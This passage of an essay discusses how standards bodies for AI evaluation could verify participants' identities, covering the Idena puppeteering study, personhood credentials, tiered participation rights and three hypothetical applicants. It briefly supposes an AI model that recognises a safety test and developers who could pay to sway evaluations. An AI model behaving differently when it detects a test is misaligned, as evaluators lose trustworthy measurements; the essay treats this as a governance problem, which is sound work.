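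Even a perfect system could not prevent people from lending or selling their credentials. Idena, an online currency project launched in 2019, aimed to give each person one account, one vote and an equal reward. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to solve six picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes, so hardly anyone could maintain more than two or three accounts alone. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found that bots failed to get in during the period they studied. But by May 2022, 23 people or groups, less than 0.6% of the total, controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. Many of them were "puppeteers", who controlled the accounts of real people, had them solve the puzzles, and paid them at best a share of a reward worth only $2 to $14 each time.

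Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman own some of its currency, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failure, except perhaps to justify the redesign that followed. The study covers one project with many casual participants, whereas a puppet in a standards group would have to do visible expert work to be useful. But AI agents could now draft much of that work, and a developer facing an expensive safety test could pay far more than $14.

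A credential also does not show its holder's interests. It could confirm that 20 members are 20 different people even if one company paid them all. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that identity checks in online networks limit who can join but not how much influence someone builds up afterwards. A committee member with a valid credential could still become the committee's editor.

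### Rights that rise with verification

A standards body can set different requirements for different kinds of participation. It could ask for very little information from people about themselves if they only send comments, and much more if their work is hard for others to check.

| Right | What the participant must show | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting | Nothing | Others can judge the argument |
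| Joining discussions and drafting | Proof that they are one person | Stops one person from imitating a consensus |
| Voting | Identity and interests, to the registrar | A vote counts whatever its reasons |
| Editing or chairing | Name, employer and clients, to everyone | Small changes of wording can escape notice |
| Holding secret test items | The same, plus a background check | Outsiders cannot inspect the items |

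The lowest level already exists in places. NIST accepts emailed input on its zero drafts, the early texts it later submits to standards bodies. It puts all submissions and attachments on the public record, so the engineer would have to be careful about what a document revealed about her.

Open commenting is safe only if nobody treats the number of comments as a measure of support. When the US Federal Communications Commission consulted the public in 2017 about repealing its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, bots generated nearly 18 million comments, according to Adler and colleagues. An editor who receives 1,000 identical comments can answer the argument once, but reporting them as 1,000 supporters would give whoever sent them a lot of influence.

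Good work alone should not move someone up a level, because Jia Tan gained control of xz that way. Under this system, a pseudonymous member of a standards committee would have to reveal her name before becoming editor, even if her excellent record made her the obvious choice.

The committee would lose some good editors as a result. Colleagues might also become suspicious of anyone who stayed at a lower level. Adler and colleagues warn that when verification is optional, others may discount contributions from people who choose not to verify themselves, or assume they have something to hide.

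### Three applicants

We can compare the designs by imagining how each would handle three cases: the engineer who knows that her company's model recognises the test, the consultant with the hidden client, and a state-backed team of five people who all have real passports and separate, real jobs.

| Design | Engineer | Consultant | State-backed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public real names | Probably stays away | Joins and omits the client | Joins |
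| No identification | Joins | Joins, and nobody can check his interests | Joins, perhaps under 20 names |
| Confidential register | Joins if she trusts the registrar | Has to lie to the registrar | Joins, but only as five people |
| Personhood credential | Joins, but can't prove where she works | Joins without having to lie | Joins, perhaps with extra credentials from its own state |
| Rights that rise with verification | Can comment at once | Can comment, but has to declare interests to vote | Can comment, and may pass every later check |

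The engineer may need only the right to comment. She could suggest rewording the prompts and rerunning the test. Any evaluator with access to the model could check whether the result changed, so the committee wouldn't need her name. If her only evidence were an internal email, the committee would need to know that she really worked for the developer. A registrar could confirm her employment without naming her, but a personhood credential could not confirm it.

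The consultant is the person the register handles best. The registrar can ask him precise questions and demand to see his contracts, and a false answer would be grounds for expulsion. He could still hide the contract with his client, but only by lying. With a personhood credential, he could keep his client secret while telling the truth about everything the system checks.

None of the designs keeps the state-backed team out. The register would limit it to five seats, and might reveal a connection if two members had the same employer. A personhood credential would normally set the same limit, but Adler and colleagues recognise that an issuer could create fraudulent credentials. If the team's government were the issuer, it could create as many extra members as it wanted. The committee would have to rely on reviewing the content, and on rules that prevent any five members from deciding much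 by themselves.

### Who would be left out

Every identity requirement excludes people who lack the necessary documents. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion lack an official digital identity for online transactions. Few of them are likely to be experts in AI evaluation, but the experts with the best reasons to want a pseudonym may include refugees and people whose governments refuse to give them identity documents.

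Nationality and residence are a bigger problem for a standards committee. Porcelli acknowledges that a system based on EU wallets would exclude residents of other countries. An ISO committee therefore could not use it alone, and even CEN and CENELEC have members from outside the EU, including Britain. The state could also stop someone from renewing their tokens by revoking their identity data, a serious weakness for anyone who needed protection from that state.

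Background checks for people who hold secret test items could have a similar effect. If the checks required a government security clearance, foreigners might find it difficult or impossible to get one, and an international body would give its most sensitive work to citizens of a few countries. Experts elsewhere would then have to trust tests they could not inspect, and the dispute over Simon and Speck suggests that some would refuse, even in allied countries.

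A body could instead require two people from different countries to approve every change to the secret items. Nobody could then replace hard tasks with impossible ones unless both agreed, and neither would need a clearance from the other's government. Both would still have to give their real names, and the work would take longer.
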